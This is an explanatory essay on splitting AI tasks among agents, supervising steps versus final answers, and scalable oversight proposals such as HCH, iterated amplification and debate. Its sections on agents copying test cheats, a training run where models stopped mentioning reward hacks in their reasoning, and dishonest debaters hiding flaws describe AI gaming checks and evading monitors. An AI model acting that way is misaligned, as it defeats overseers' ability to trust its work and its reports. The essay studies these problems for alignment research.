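As models have improved, the advantage of dividing work has probably shrunk for teams that organise themselves, at least on tasks that a single model now does well. Tran and Kiela found that better versions of Gemini improved both approaches without giving the divided one a consistent lead. The expert plan, however, helped stronger models more. GPT-4o, the oldest model, gained nothing from it, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B gained 10 points and GPT-5 gained almost 40. A model has to be good enough to get the individual steps right before a good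 plan can help. The newest models in these comparisons are about a year old, so the range of tasks for which one agent is enough may have changed since.

### Choosing whether to divide

If dividing helps with some tasks and harms others, a system could decide each time whether to divide. Liu and colleagues built a system that reads a question and picks one of six methods, from answering directly to planning a network of subtasks. It then rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, it tries another method, up to three times.

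About 85% of the system's final answers came from methods that use a single request. On a programming test, the system got 88.6% right by choosing among methods, compared with 89.9% for the best fixed method, which alternates between reasoning and acting. On that test and one that requires linking facts, it used about a quarter as many tokens as the methods did on average.

Both the choice of starting method and the confidence check contributed. When the system started with a random method, its score on the programming test fell to 87.2% and it used more than three times as many tokens. Without the confidence check, it scored 86.0%. These differences amount to only a few problems. A model can also be confident in a wrong answer, as GPT-5-mini was on the deception questions.

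Liu and colleagues also found that using a larger model to carry out the subtasks improved mathematics scores much more than using a larger model to plan them. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that a weak manager with strong workers did slightly better than the reverse. The plan still matters, since the expert plan for the share-price task made a very large difference, but a somewhat larger model may not write a much better plan.

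A system can also change how it divides the work as it goes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *MetaDecomp*, describe an agent that starts with a plan and revises it in response to what happens. It draws on a memory of procedures from earlier successes, organised by how far a task has progressed. The agent used fewer tokens than two other methods in all five settings they tested. However, it learns its own way of describing progress, which may not match the stages a person would choose. A plan like this might give the doctor a better result but be harder to check.

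### Agents that copy a cheat

Dividing work among agents also lets them influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The agents had instructions not to cheat and to report a task they couldn't complete. Some cheated anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer that test required.

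When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read their teammates' code in a record, which labelled any program that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw a cheating program labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This undermines voting and other methods that rely on independent errors. If five agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, a majority cheats in only about 0.3% of cases. If all five have seen an accepted cheat and each cheats 94% of the time, a majority cheats in 99.8% of cases. Their agreement would look like strong support for a bad program.

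Rejecting cheats did not stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. A rejected cheat may still show an agent how to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent worked better, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

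Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of agents with none. But the effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

These percentages don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every problem had a test that agents could pass only by cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents were also solving whole problems rather than subtasks of one job. But agents that share a job usually share a record too, so the results are a good reason not to treat their errors as independent.

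Passing on less context can make cheating less likely to carry over to the next problem. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. This is another reason to have two models screen trials independently, as Xie and colleagues did.

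## Is it better to check an AI's steps or only its final answer?

A reviewer who checks only whether a program passes its tests will count one that cheats as a success. Checking only the final answer can also miss faulty steps in simple arithmetic, even when there is no cheating.

Suppose a patient takes 2 tablets twice a day for 10 days, and a model has to work out how many she needs. It writes:

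1. She takes 2 tablets, 2 times a day. Adding these gives 2 + 2 = 4 tablets a day.
2. 4 × 10 = 40, so she needs 40 tablets.

The answer is right, but the first step adds where it should multiply. If the dose were 3 tablets twice a day, the same method would give 50 tablets instead of 60.

Because the final answer, 40, matches the answer key, outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, including its bad method. Process supervision marks the first step as wrong, but judging that step takes someone who understands the problem, whereas a program can compare two numbers with very little computation.

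### School mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two methods on a language task. It used a DeepMind language model and a set of school word problems.

The researchers trained one version of the model on outcomes by having it write 96 solutions to each problem, training it on those with the right final answer, and repeating the process. They trained another on steps by having it imitate solutions that people had written. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a *reward model* chose among them. A reward model is a second model trained to score solutions. One, the "answer grader" below, learned from whether final answers were right. Another, the "step grader", learned from people's judgements of each step.

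People then looked for mistakes in the reasoning of 200 solutions with right answers from each system.

| Training | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcomes | Answer grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Steps | Answer grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
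| Steps | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on steps made little difference to the final answers but reduced faulty reasoning. With a majority vote, the model trained on final answers reached the right answer through faulty reasoning on about 15 of every 100 problems, compared with about 9 for the model trained to imitate people. One of its solutions reached the right answer but included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

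The figures for reasoning are noisy because people often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. In the top row, both reviewers found a mistake in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. The 19.8% is the average of these two figures. Such disagreement is also a problem for process supervision, since its labels come from people making the same kind of judgement.

The answer grader did almost as well as the step grader, even though it was trained only on final answers. Its verdicts matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step was easier for the grader than working out the answer. They warn that this finding may not hold in fields other than mathematics, because a bad step there can help produce a good result. For example, an assistant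 could raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

A system can also use a grader's scores to decide when not to answer. When the step-trained model skipped the 30% of problems that the step grader scored lowest, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7% on the rest. That was about a fivefold reduction, compared with threefold for the outcome-trained model. For the doctor with 40 drug trials, a system that left 12 of them for her to read might be more useful than one that answered for all 40.

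### Harder problems and far more labels

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that step feedback had a clear advantage on competition mathematics. They used models based on GPT-4 and tested only how well graders chose among solutions, without using the graders to train the model that wrote the solutions.

People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, usually stopping at the first wrong step. The researchers mostly chose solutions with wrong answers that the best grader so far had rated highly, because these showed the grader's mistakes. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

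The step grader estimated the chance that each step was right and multiplied these chances to score the whole solution. This is a softer version of the weakest-link rule, since a single step with a 10% chance of being right caps the score at 10%. Both methods tend to give longer solutions lower scores.

The step grader chose a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 recent exam questions that the model couldn't have seen in training, it chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer grader and 61.3% for a majority vote.

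This comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two graders had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues then trained smaller graders on identical solutions, using labels from the large step grader instead of people. The graders trained on step labels again did better, whatever the amount of data. Training on the large grader's overall verdict on each solution also worked better than training on a check of the final answer, because the large grader could reject solutions like the one about the tablets. But this experiment depends on the large grader being a good substitute for people.

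Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to the amount of feedback. The step grader in the earlier study learned from fewer than 10,000 step labels, about an eightieth as many as theirs. In their own data, a little step feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, which is consistent with the earlier result.

The difficulty of the problems probably matters too, because when most attempts fail, a grader learns very little from being told that another one failed. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them. If half of all solutions are wrong, the grader gets 1 bit of information from learning whether a solution is right, and about 2.7 bits in total if it also learns where the first mistake is. If nine in ten are wrong, the figures are 0.47 and 3.5 bits. Step feedback is then more than seven times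 as informative as feedback on the final answer alone, compared with less than three times on the easier problems.

In both studies, the people who labelled steps could see the right answer, and in the earlier one they also had a full model solution. The doctor has neither, so these results don't show how well she could judge the steps of her review.

### Going back to final answers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model without grading steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a first version, R1-Zero, learned from problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A solution with reward r then received the score

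(r − average reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. This leaves out a reward for using the correct format. Training makes everything in a right solution more likely, so a bad step that happens to lead to the right answer gets the same credit as a good one. Even so, the model's accuracy on a competition for strong school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

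*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises why DeepSeek dropped step graders. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A model trained against a step grader also learns to exploit the grader's mistakes (*reward hacking*), and retraining the grader to keep up takes a lot of resources. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that making models reason as people do might prevent them from finding better methods.

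The first two reasons apply only to checking steps, but reward hacking can affect any learned grader, including one that judges only final answers. DeepSeek still used learned graders for tasks such as writing, where no simple program can check the result. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

So DeepSeek's success is strong evidence for outcome supervision where a program can check the answer, and much weaker evidence elsewhere. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly suggests that rewarding outcomes alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. It also argues that R1 would not have learned to correct itself if a grader had judged every step. This is plausible. R1-Zero increasingly wrote "wait" and went back over its work, and a grader that rejects a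 solution at its first wrong step would punish a model even for a mistake it later fixed.

However, rewarding only outcomes left R1-Zero's reasoning hard to follow, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek then rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

### Can a model find the first mistake?

Developers still build step graders to choose among solutions and to find mistakes. *MM-PRM* (2025) presents one for problems that include images and describes how to avoid paying people to label every step. Developers instead have a model finish a solution many times from the same point and count how often it reaches the right answer. If it usually does, they treat the steps up to that point as sound.

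This takes little effort, but it has the same weakness as outcome supervision. In the tablet problem, almost every continuation from "4 tablets a day" would reach 40, so the faulty first step would get a high mark.

Testing whether a grader can find mistakes also requires care, because most steps are right. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) tested models as graders on 1,152 of the steps that people had labelled for OpenAI. Of these, 129 (11.2%) contained errors, so a grader that approved every step would have 88.8% accuracy while finding no mistakes. The steps came from about 150 solutions, and people usually stopped labelling at the first mistake, so most of the solutions must have contained a mistake.

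Finding the first mistake is harder than judging a single step, because the grader also has to approve every good step before it. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5% of good steps and catches 80% of bad ones. It would judge about 93% of the steps in this test correctly. But if the first mistake were in the seventh step, the grader would find it only 59% of the time (0.95⁶ × 0.8). In the other 41% of cases, it would reject an earlier good step or miss the mistake.

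### Repairing the subtask that failed

When the steps are separate subtasks, a person can look through them to find out why an answer is wrong. Reppert and colleagues used this in a method they called *iterated decomposition*. A developer divides a task in a simple way and runs it on examples with known answers. The developer traces each wrong answer to the subtask that caused it, improves that subtask or divides it further, and tries again.

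One task was to decide whether a medical trial had used a placebo. The early version of Elicit that answered from a single paragraph got 14 of 48 trials wrong. All 14 had used a placebo, and each time the program failed to pick the passage that showed this most clearly.

Reppert and colleagues replaced this subtask with two others. In one, the program assessed what each paragraph suggested about a placebo and combined the answers. In the other, it followed the researchers' own approach, listing the groups of patients and checking whether any had received a placebo. The new program got 47 of the 48 trials right, but the record of its steps showed that almost all the improvement came from going through the paragraphs and very little from the other subtask, even though a person could easily understand it.

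These are the results on examples that the researchers had set aside for testing:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| Identify the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% |
| Identify the groups in each experiment | 55% | 86% |
| Report how well patients kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

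Some of the test sets were small. For example, the number of trials with correctly described placebos rose from 5 to 13 out of 20. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first task, almost as high as the elaborate program, though it described only 10% of the placebos correctly.

The results are stronger evidence for diagnosing problems in a divided task than for dividing it in the first place, because the original program already had two subtasks. The closest thing to an undivided version put the paper into a single request, and scored 69% and 30% on the two placebo tasks. Adding subtasks didn't always help. A step to discard irrelevant paragraphs lowered accuracy from 61% to 54% on the question of how well patients kept to the treatment. The biggest improvement came from showing the model examples of good answers.

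The researchers needed the known answers to detect errors and the steps to locate them. Checking only the steps can miss errors made when combining their results. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models that had answered every subquestion correctly still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time.

### Are the written steps the real ones?

Checking steps is only useful if the answer depends on them and not on something else, such as a hint from the user. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

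In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether dividing a question makes a model's reasoning more faithful. They gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude 1,200 questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. In the first, ordinary method, the model wrote out its reasoning and then answered. In the second, it wrote subquestions, such as when each band formed, and answered them in the same response. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a separate request that didn't contain the original question, then received the original question and all the subquestion answers in a final request.

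Nobody can directly observe a model's real reasoning, so the researchers used indirect tests. They cut the written reasoning short to see whether the model would still give the same answer. They also inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model may not have been using its written reasoning. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion as a reason, so any fall in accuracy meant that something outside the written reasoning had influenced the answer.

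| | Ordinary written reasoning | Subquestions in one response | Subquestions in separate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Separate requests made the reasoning more faithful on both tests, and the model needed more of its reasoning before it settled on an answer. Putting the subquestions in one response gave a mixed result because the model became more sensitive to inserted mistakes but also to the user's suggestion. The greater sensitivity to the suggestion makes sense, since the model could still see it while answering each subquestion.

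Using separate requests lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, from 86.0% with ordinary reasoning to 81.8%. The model scored 79.7% when it answered directly after seeing examples, so separate requests kept only a third of the 6.3 points that ordinary reasoning added. Part of the loss seems to have occurred because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question.

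The test with inserted mistakes is hard to interpret because an unchanged answer could mean either that the model ignored its reasoning or that it noticed the mistake and corrected it. Even with separate requests, about two thirds of the inserted mistakes left the answer unchanged. The final request still included the original question, so the model could answer it without using the subanswers. When an answer depends more on its steps, a bad step is more likely to spoil it, so checking faithful steps is both more useful and more necessary. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, which is now very old.

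### Penalising what a model writes

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

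During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If there were 100 hacks at the start, the 26% rise would make 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The problem grew by about a quarter, but someone who counted suspicious words would have thought it had shrunk by more than half.

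In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty caused the change, but two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models.

Google's result is compatible with OpenAI's good results from step feedback. OpenAI's graders only chose among finished solutions, so the model that wrote them couldn't learn from the graders which steps scored well. A model trained against a step grader can learn to write steps that get high scores. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, the grader judged only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but when it trained R1 to be harmless, the grader judged the reasoning too.

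### Byrnes's objection

Even if a model's steps are honest, a person may not be able to tell which ones are good. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises this objection to a version of process supervision that he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, who also writes about AI risk. In this version, the AI thinks about its next step without access to the outside world and then proposes an action. A person judges some of these proposals, and developers train the AI only on those judgements, not on the results of its actions. The AI might think for five hours with nobody watching, whereas Ought's version limits how much can happen between visible steps.

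Byrnes agrees that this removes one danger. Ordinary outcome training rewards an AI for acquiring money or influence during a task if that improves its result. Under this approach, the reward never depends on the result. Uesato and colleagues make a similar argument about an assistant that changes its users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

Byrnes's main objection is that such an AI would not be very useful. It would learn to propose whatever looks best to the person judging the next step, whether or not that helps the project. Suppose an AI that is designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This could be an excellent idea, for reasons the AI discovered over weeks of work. The judge would have to pick it out from thousands of questions that sound just as reasonable, which could mean redoing much of the project. Byrnes expects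 the same problem with steps that are valuable only for what the AI might learn from them, and with good moves that no person would have thought of.

He also objects that the method doesn't control what happens while the AI is thinking. An AI that is good at planning may develop aims of its own, and a harmless-looking proposal could be the first step of a plan that the judge doesn't recognise.

Karnofsky accepts that the AI would learn to make its proposals look better than they are, but argues that this kind of habit doesn't lead to an AI escaping human control. Byrnes mostly agrees, though he still worries about aims that the AI develops in other ways. Another option is to allow very little thinking between visible steps, as Ought proposed. Byrnes thinks this would be safer, but doubts that such an AI could accomplish much.

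Lightman and colleagues offer evidence against the claim that process supervision makes AI less useful. In their experiments, feedback on steps gave better results, so the "alignment tax", safety researchers' term for the performance lost to a safety measure, was negative. But Byrnes allows that the tax might be zero or negative for current systems, and expects it to become high only for AIs that can work things out for themselves over a long project. The people who labelled steps for OpenAI also had context that he expects a judge to lack, because they could see the problem, the solution so far and the right answer.

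Giving judges more time and help from other AIs would reduce the problem, but Byrnes doubts that this would eliminate it. Uesato and colleagues concede that process supervision requires more human understanding. They give the example of computer chip design, where a developer can reward an AI for a small, low-power layout without knowing why it works, but would need detailed expert knowledge to judge each design decision.

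In the drug review, an AI might propose writing to one trial's investigators to ask how they defined relapse. If the doctor hasn't read the trials, she can't easily tell whether asking is worth a two-week delay. She could tell once the reply arrived, but this version of process supervision would not use the reply to train the AI.

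## Can every hard task be divided into parts that people can judge?

The doctor could judge the AI's proposal to write to the investigators if someone divided "is this worth two weeks?" into smaller questions she could answer herself. Some plans for supervising very capable AI depend on the strong claim that any question the AI can answer can be reduced to subquestions that a person can answer or check. If that is true, a person could supervise an AI that knows far more than they do.

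The experiments described so far support the claim that people can divide some useful tasks into parts they can judge. The dispute here is only over the stronger claim that people can divide every hard task this way, which a single exception would refute.

### A person who consults copies of themselves

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines that someone called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and thought it was the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment". Ought's thought experiment about delegating to copies of yourself is a version of HCH with a time limit.

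One reader asked how such a chain could produce an answer if every Hugh passes the question on. Another replied that Hugh should answer the questions he can and divide the rest. To prove a theorem, he might ask for proofs of three smaller results that together imply it. A copy who receives one of these results can prove it or divide it further.

A third reader asked what people could achieve if each had one day and could ask ten questions, and the tree had ten levels. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people, who together think for three million years. Christiano guessed that they could get roughly from "no calculus to general relativity". The reader doubted this, because a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. For Christiano to be right, the people in the tree would together have to work out a theory that none of them had time to learn.

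### Training an AI on divided work

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a training method called *iterated amplification*. A person divides a question into subquestions, copies of the AI answer them, and the person combines the results. The AI then learns to give the combined answer by itself. In the next round, the person works with copies of this slightly better AI and can handle slightly harder questions.

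One of the five artificial tasks used to test the method was like following a card through the same shuffle of 64 cards, repeated many times. To find where a card is after 40 shuffles, the system asks where it is after 20, and then where a card in that position would be after 20 more. An AI that can answer for 20 shuffles can therefore help produce the training examples for 40.

The AI trained with amplification learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on the right answers. Those models needed tens of millions of right answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 requests for help with dividing questions, depending on the task. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

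But a program took the person's place in these experiments, and the researchers had already programmed it to divide each task. The results show that an AI can learn from a good division once somebody has found one. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

For real tasks, they offer an argument and the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. A person could ask about the usefulness, cost and risks of each design, then divide cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Combining the answers would still require value judgements, such as how much risk to accept.

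The argument is that the division doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of the AI do even 10% better together than one copy alone, the AI can learn from them and start the next round at a higher level. If every round added 10% and training lost none of it, 25 rounds would multiply performance by about 11. This works only while a group of copies can beat a single copy, and the strong claim requires that to be true at every level of performance.

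The finished AI answers in one go and may solve the problem quite differently from the way the person divided it. Its user therefore receives only a result, as in unstructured delegation, and has to trust the training.

### The infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, attacked these proposals in a 2022 essay. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and asked why anyone would expect it to work better than finite ones. He warned that the essay was deliberately one-sided and harsher than his considered view.

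Wentworth argues that people are bad at dividing unfamiliar intellectual problems, and that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knows this. He also cites the poor results of Ought's relay. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, and he is more hopeful about mathematics. But he thinks most companies face problems more like writing a contract, where the lawyer knows the law and the business owner knows what the business needs. He expects that an owner who also knew the law would usually write a much better contract than the two of them could together. He is judging from experience and offers no measurements.

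An engineer who replied to the essay had seen something similar. A team of ten could design a better device than any one member could, but only because they constantly explained their work to each other. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem in the laser was to change the algorithm, and someone who had been told only about the laser would never have thought of that.

Wentworth adds that a plan for making AI safe would require people to divide every problem it involved, because one that nobody could divide might ruin the result. Even if people could divide 99% of problems, a plan with hundreds of problems would probably include one they couldn't. The plan might still succeed if a person could judge that problem whole, or if there were a way to avoid it.

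Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, replied that human organisations are a poor guide to HCH. Economists attribute much of the inefficiency in firms and markets to conflicting interests among the people in them, and copies of one person would not have such conflicts. Christiano and colleagues had made the same point in 2018.

Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups where about 20 people mostly shared the same goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter described a shared house early in the pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours each week negotiating what each was allowed to do. They saved most of this time by charging each other $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID-19. Even people with the same goal need some way to find out how their choices affect everyone else.

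Dai replied that even if coordination takes a lot of work, this might not matter to a system with unlimited free labour. That is a good defence of HCH as an ideal, but every copy in a real system uses resources. Dai was also sceptical of HCH overall, and mainly thought Wentworth was too confident.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out another difference. A company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, whereas a developer can work out a good procedure once and have every copy of an AI follow it. Wentworth found this more convincing, but said that if the proposals depend on it, people should be testing it. Shah had also predicted that the relay would go badly, but he would have been much more optimistic with 30 minutes per player. The relay's failure is therefore weak evidence against dividing work into longer turns.

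Jungwon Byun, who co-wrote Ought's essay on supervising process, thought people could go on forever citing real-world examples for and against dividing problems. She preferred to ask how results should change researchers' minds, and suggested borrowing ideas such as preregistration. Wentworth replied that the existing economy provides far more evidence than experiments do, at far lower cost.

Breaking work into understandable parts does make AI-assisted work more reliable, but the evidence is hard to interpret. If a company divides a task badly, someone else might still be able to divide it well. A large company's success doesn't show that small tasks are enough, because a few of its employees may understand most of the problem.

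### Wrong answers that persuade

Wentworth also described how HCH could fail even if everyone in it is honest and wants the same thing. Suppose someone far down the tree ignores the question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, giving a compelling but mistaken argument. The reader one level up is convinced and passes the message on. Most such messages go no further, but the ones that reach the top are the most persuasive of those written by an enormous number of people, whether or not they are true.

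The tree with ten levels has a billion people at the bottom. If one in a million of them writes such a message, there are 1,000 messages, and each has to get past eight readers to reach the person at the top. If each reader passes a message on half the time, about four arrive. If readers pass on only 5%, the chance that even one arrives is about 1 in 26 million. Each extra level multiplies the number of writers by ten, so a deeper tree delivers more bad messages to the top if readers pass on more than 10% of them, and fewer if they pass on less.

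Nobody knows the real rates, and Wentworth doesn't estimate them. But in Vaid's experiments, AI agents readily copied a cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it, so bad ideas can spread among agents. Christiano accepted a related problem with his definition. If some answer were so persuasive that every Hugh who read it repeated it, the machine could return that answer to every question and still answer exactly as Hugh would.

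Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if the people in the tree could run experiments. Looking things up should help for the same reason. Eight readers in a row might believe a false claim about a drug trial that any of them could have caught by opening the trial report.

### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate* is another proposal that depends on dividing arguments into parts. One AI gives an answer, a second AI tries to show that it is wrong, and a person judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large piece of software. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value, and the two AIs argue about smaller and smaller details until they disagree only about which version of a library the program uses. A person can check that without reading the rest of the code.

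*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the assumption behind this formally. An answer y to a question x is right if and only if

∃c₁ ∀c₂ … ∃c₂ₙ₋₁ ∀c₂ₙ v(x, y, c₁, …, c₂ₙ) = true

The odd-numbered c's are arguments for the answer, the even-numbered ones are the opponent's replies, and v is the judge's verdict. The formula means that the AI defending the answer has an opening argument such that, whatever the opponent replies, the defender has another argument, and so on until the judge accepts. If harder questions can have more rounds, formulas of this kind cover every problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took an extremely long time.

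This falls short of the strong claim because the formula shows only that a winning argument exists, and the AI also has to find it. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported a serious problem with finding such arguments in debates between people. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

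Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is a prime number. A quick test gives the answer. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2^8,050 by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime. But the test doesn't reveal which numbers divide it. A dishonest debater can therefore argue that it is prime, in three steps:

1. No number from 2 to 30 divides it.
2. No number from 31 to 60 divides it.
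3. No number from 61 to 89 divides it.

These steps would be enough, because any number below 8,100 that isn't prime has a factor below 90. The honest debater knows from the test that one of the steps is false, but not which one. Anyone can find the mistake in a few minutes when the number is this small (8,051 is 83 × 97). If the number has thousands of digits, a computer can still run the test, but no known practical method will find the factors. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting the ranges, and a judge who checks a few of them will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

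Barnes and Christiano think judges could learn to recognise this trick. They were more worried by the debates about physics questions, where bad arguments looked much like good ones. To build such a bad argument, a debater asserts several subclaims, each of which is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent subclaims like this are all true is about 1 in 1,000. The argument then almost certainly contains a flaw, but even the debater who built it doesn't know where.

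In Ought's claim trees, by contrast, someone who had read the film review could often say what was missing.

The judge can't side with whoever says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say this about a sound argument. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either, because almost every step in the bad argument is right too.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any claim supported by an argument whose steps a person could understand, however long the argument. They now think debate works only if the argument is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws don't matter. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something because of long experience, but unable to write down steps that a layperson could check. AI systems may have the same difficulty. *Debate, Oracles,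 and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning can be short while the version a person could judge is too long for the AI to write out.

### Putting a probability on each step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that a debater can say "one of these is wrong, but I don't know which" without losing. In their *prover-estimator debate*, one AI (the prover) divides a claim into subclaims and the other (the estimator) gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and is rewarded for being right. The process repeats on that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

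Suppose a dishonest prover divides the possible factors of a huge number into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The estimator knows that exactly one range contains a factor, but not which one, so it gives each range a 99% chance of containing none. It can still say that the main claim is certainly false. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it can't expect to gain by challenging any of these estimates.

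Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average gains close to zero without using much more computing than the prover. This result holds only when the prover divides each claim into a few subclaims, because the computing needed grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and makes a *stable* argument.

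An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. A low ρ means a stable argument.

Suppose 30 of the doctor's 40 trials found that the drug works, and she wants to know whether most trials support it. She would lose the majority only if at least ten of those 30 results were wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average number of wrong results is 0.3, so ten or more can be wrong at most 3% of the time, even if the errors always occur together. So ρ is 3. But an argument with 30 steps that must all be right can fail up to 30% of the time if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, so its ρ is 30.

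The size of ρ matters a lot in training. The proof guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is divided. With four divisions, that is 1/243 when ρ is 3 and about 1/24 million when ρ is 30. A reward that small would be impossible to distinguish from noise.

The method therefore rejects some true answers, but a dishonest prover can't use an unstable argument to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. Safety isn't enough to support the strong claim, though, which is that people can establish every right answer the AI has.

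*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarized the work for the Alignment Forum. In a reply, Elizabeth Barnes praised the work but said that it doesn't solve the original examples, and noted that the method ruled out arguments in which every step has to be right. Three of the researchers also found an error in the main theorem of an early version of the paper and fixed it by changing the definition of stability. The July 2026 version can handle long chains in principle, but the tiny rewards remain a problem.

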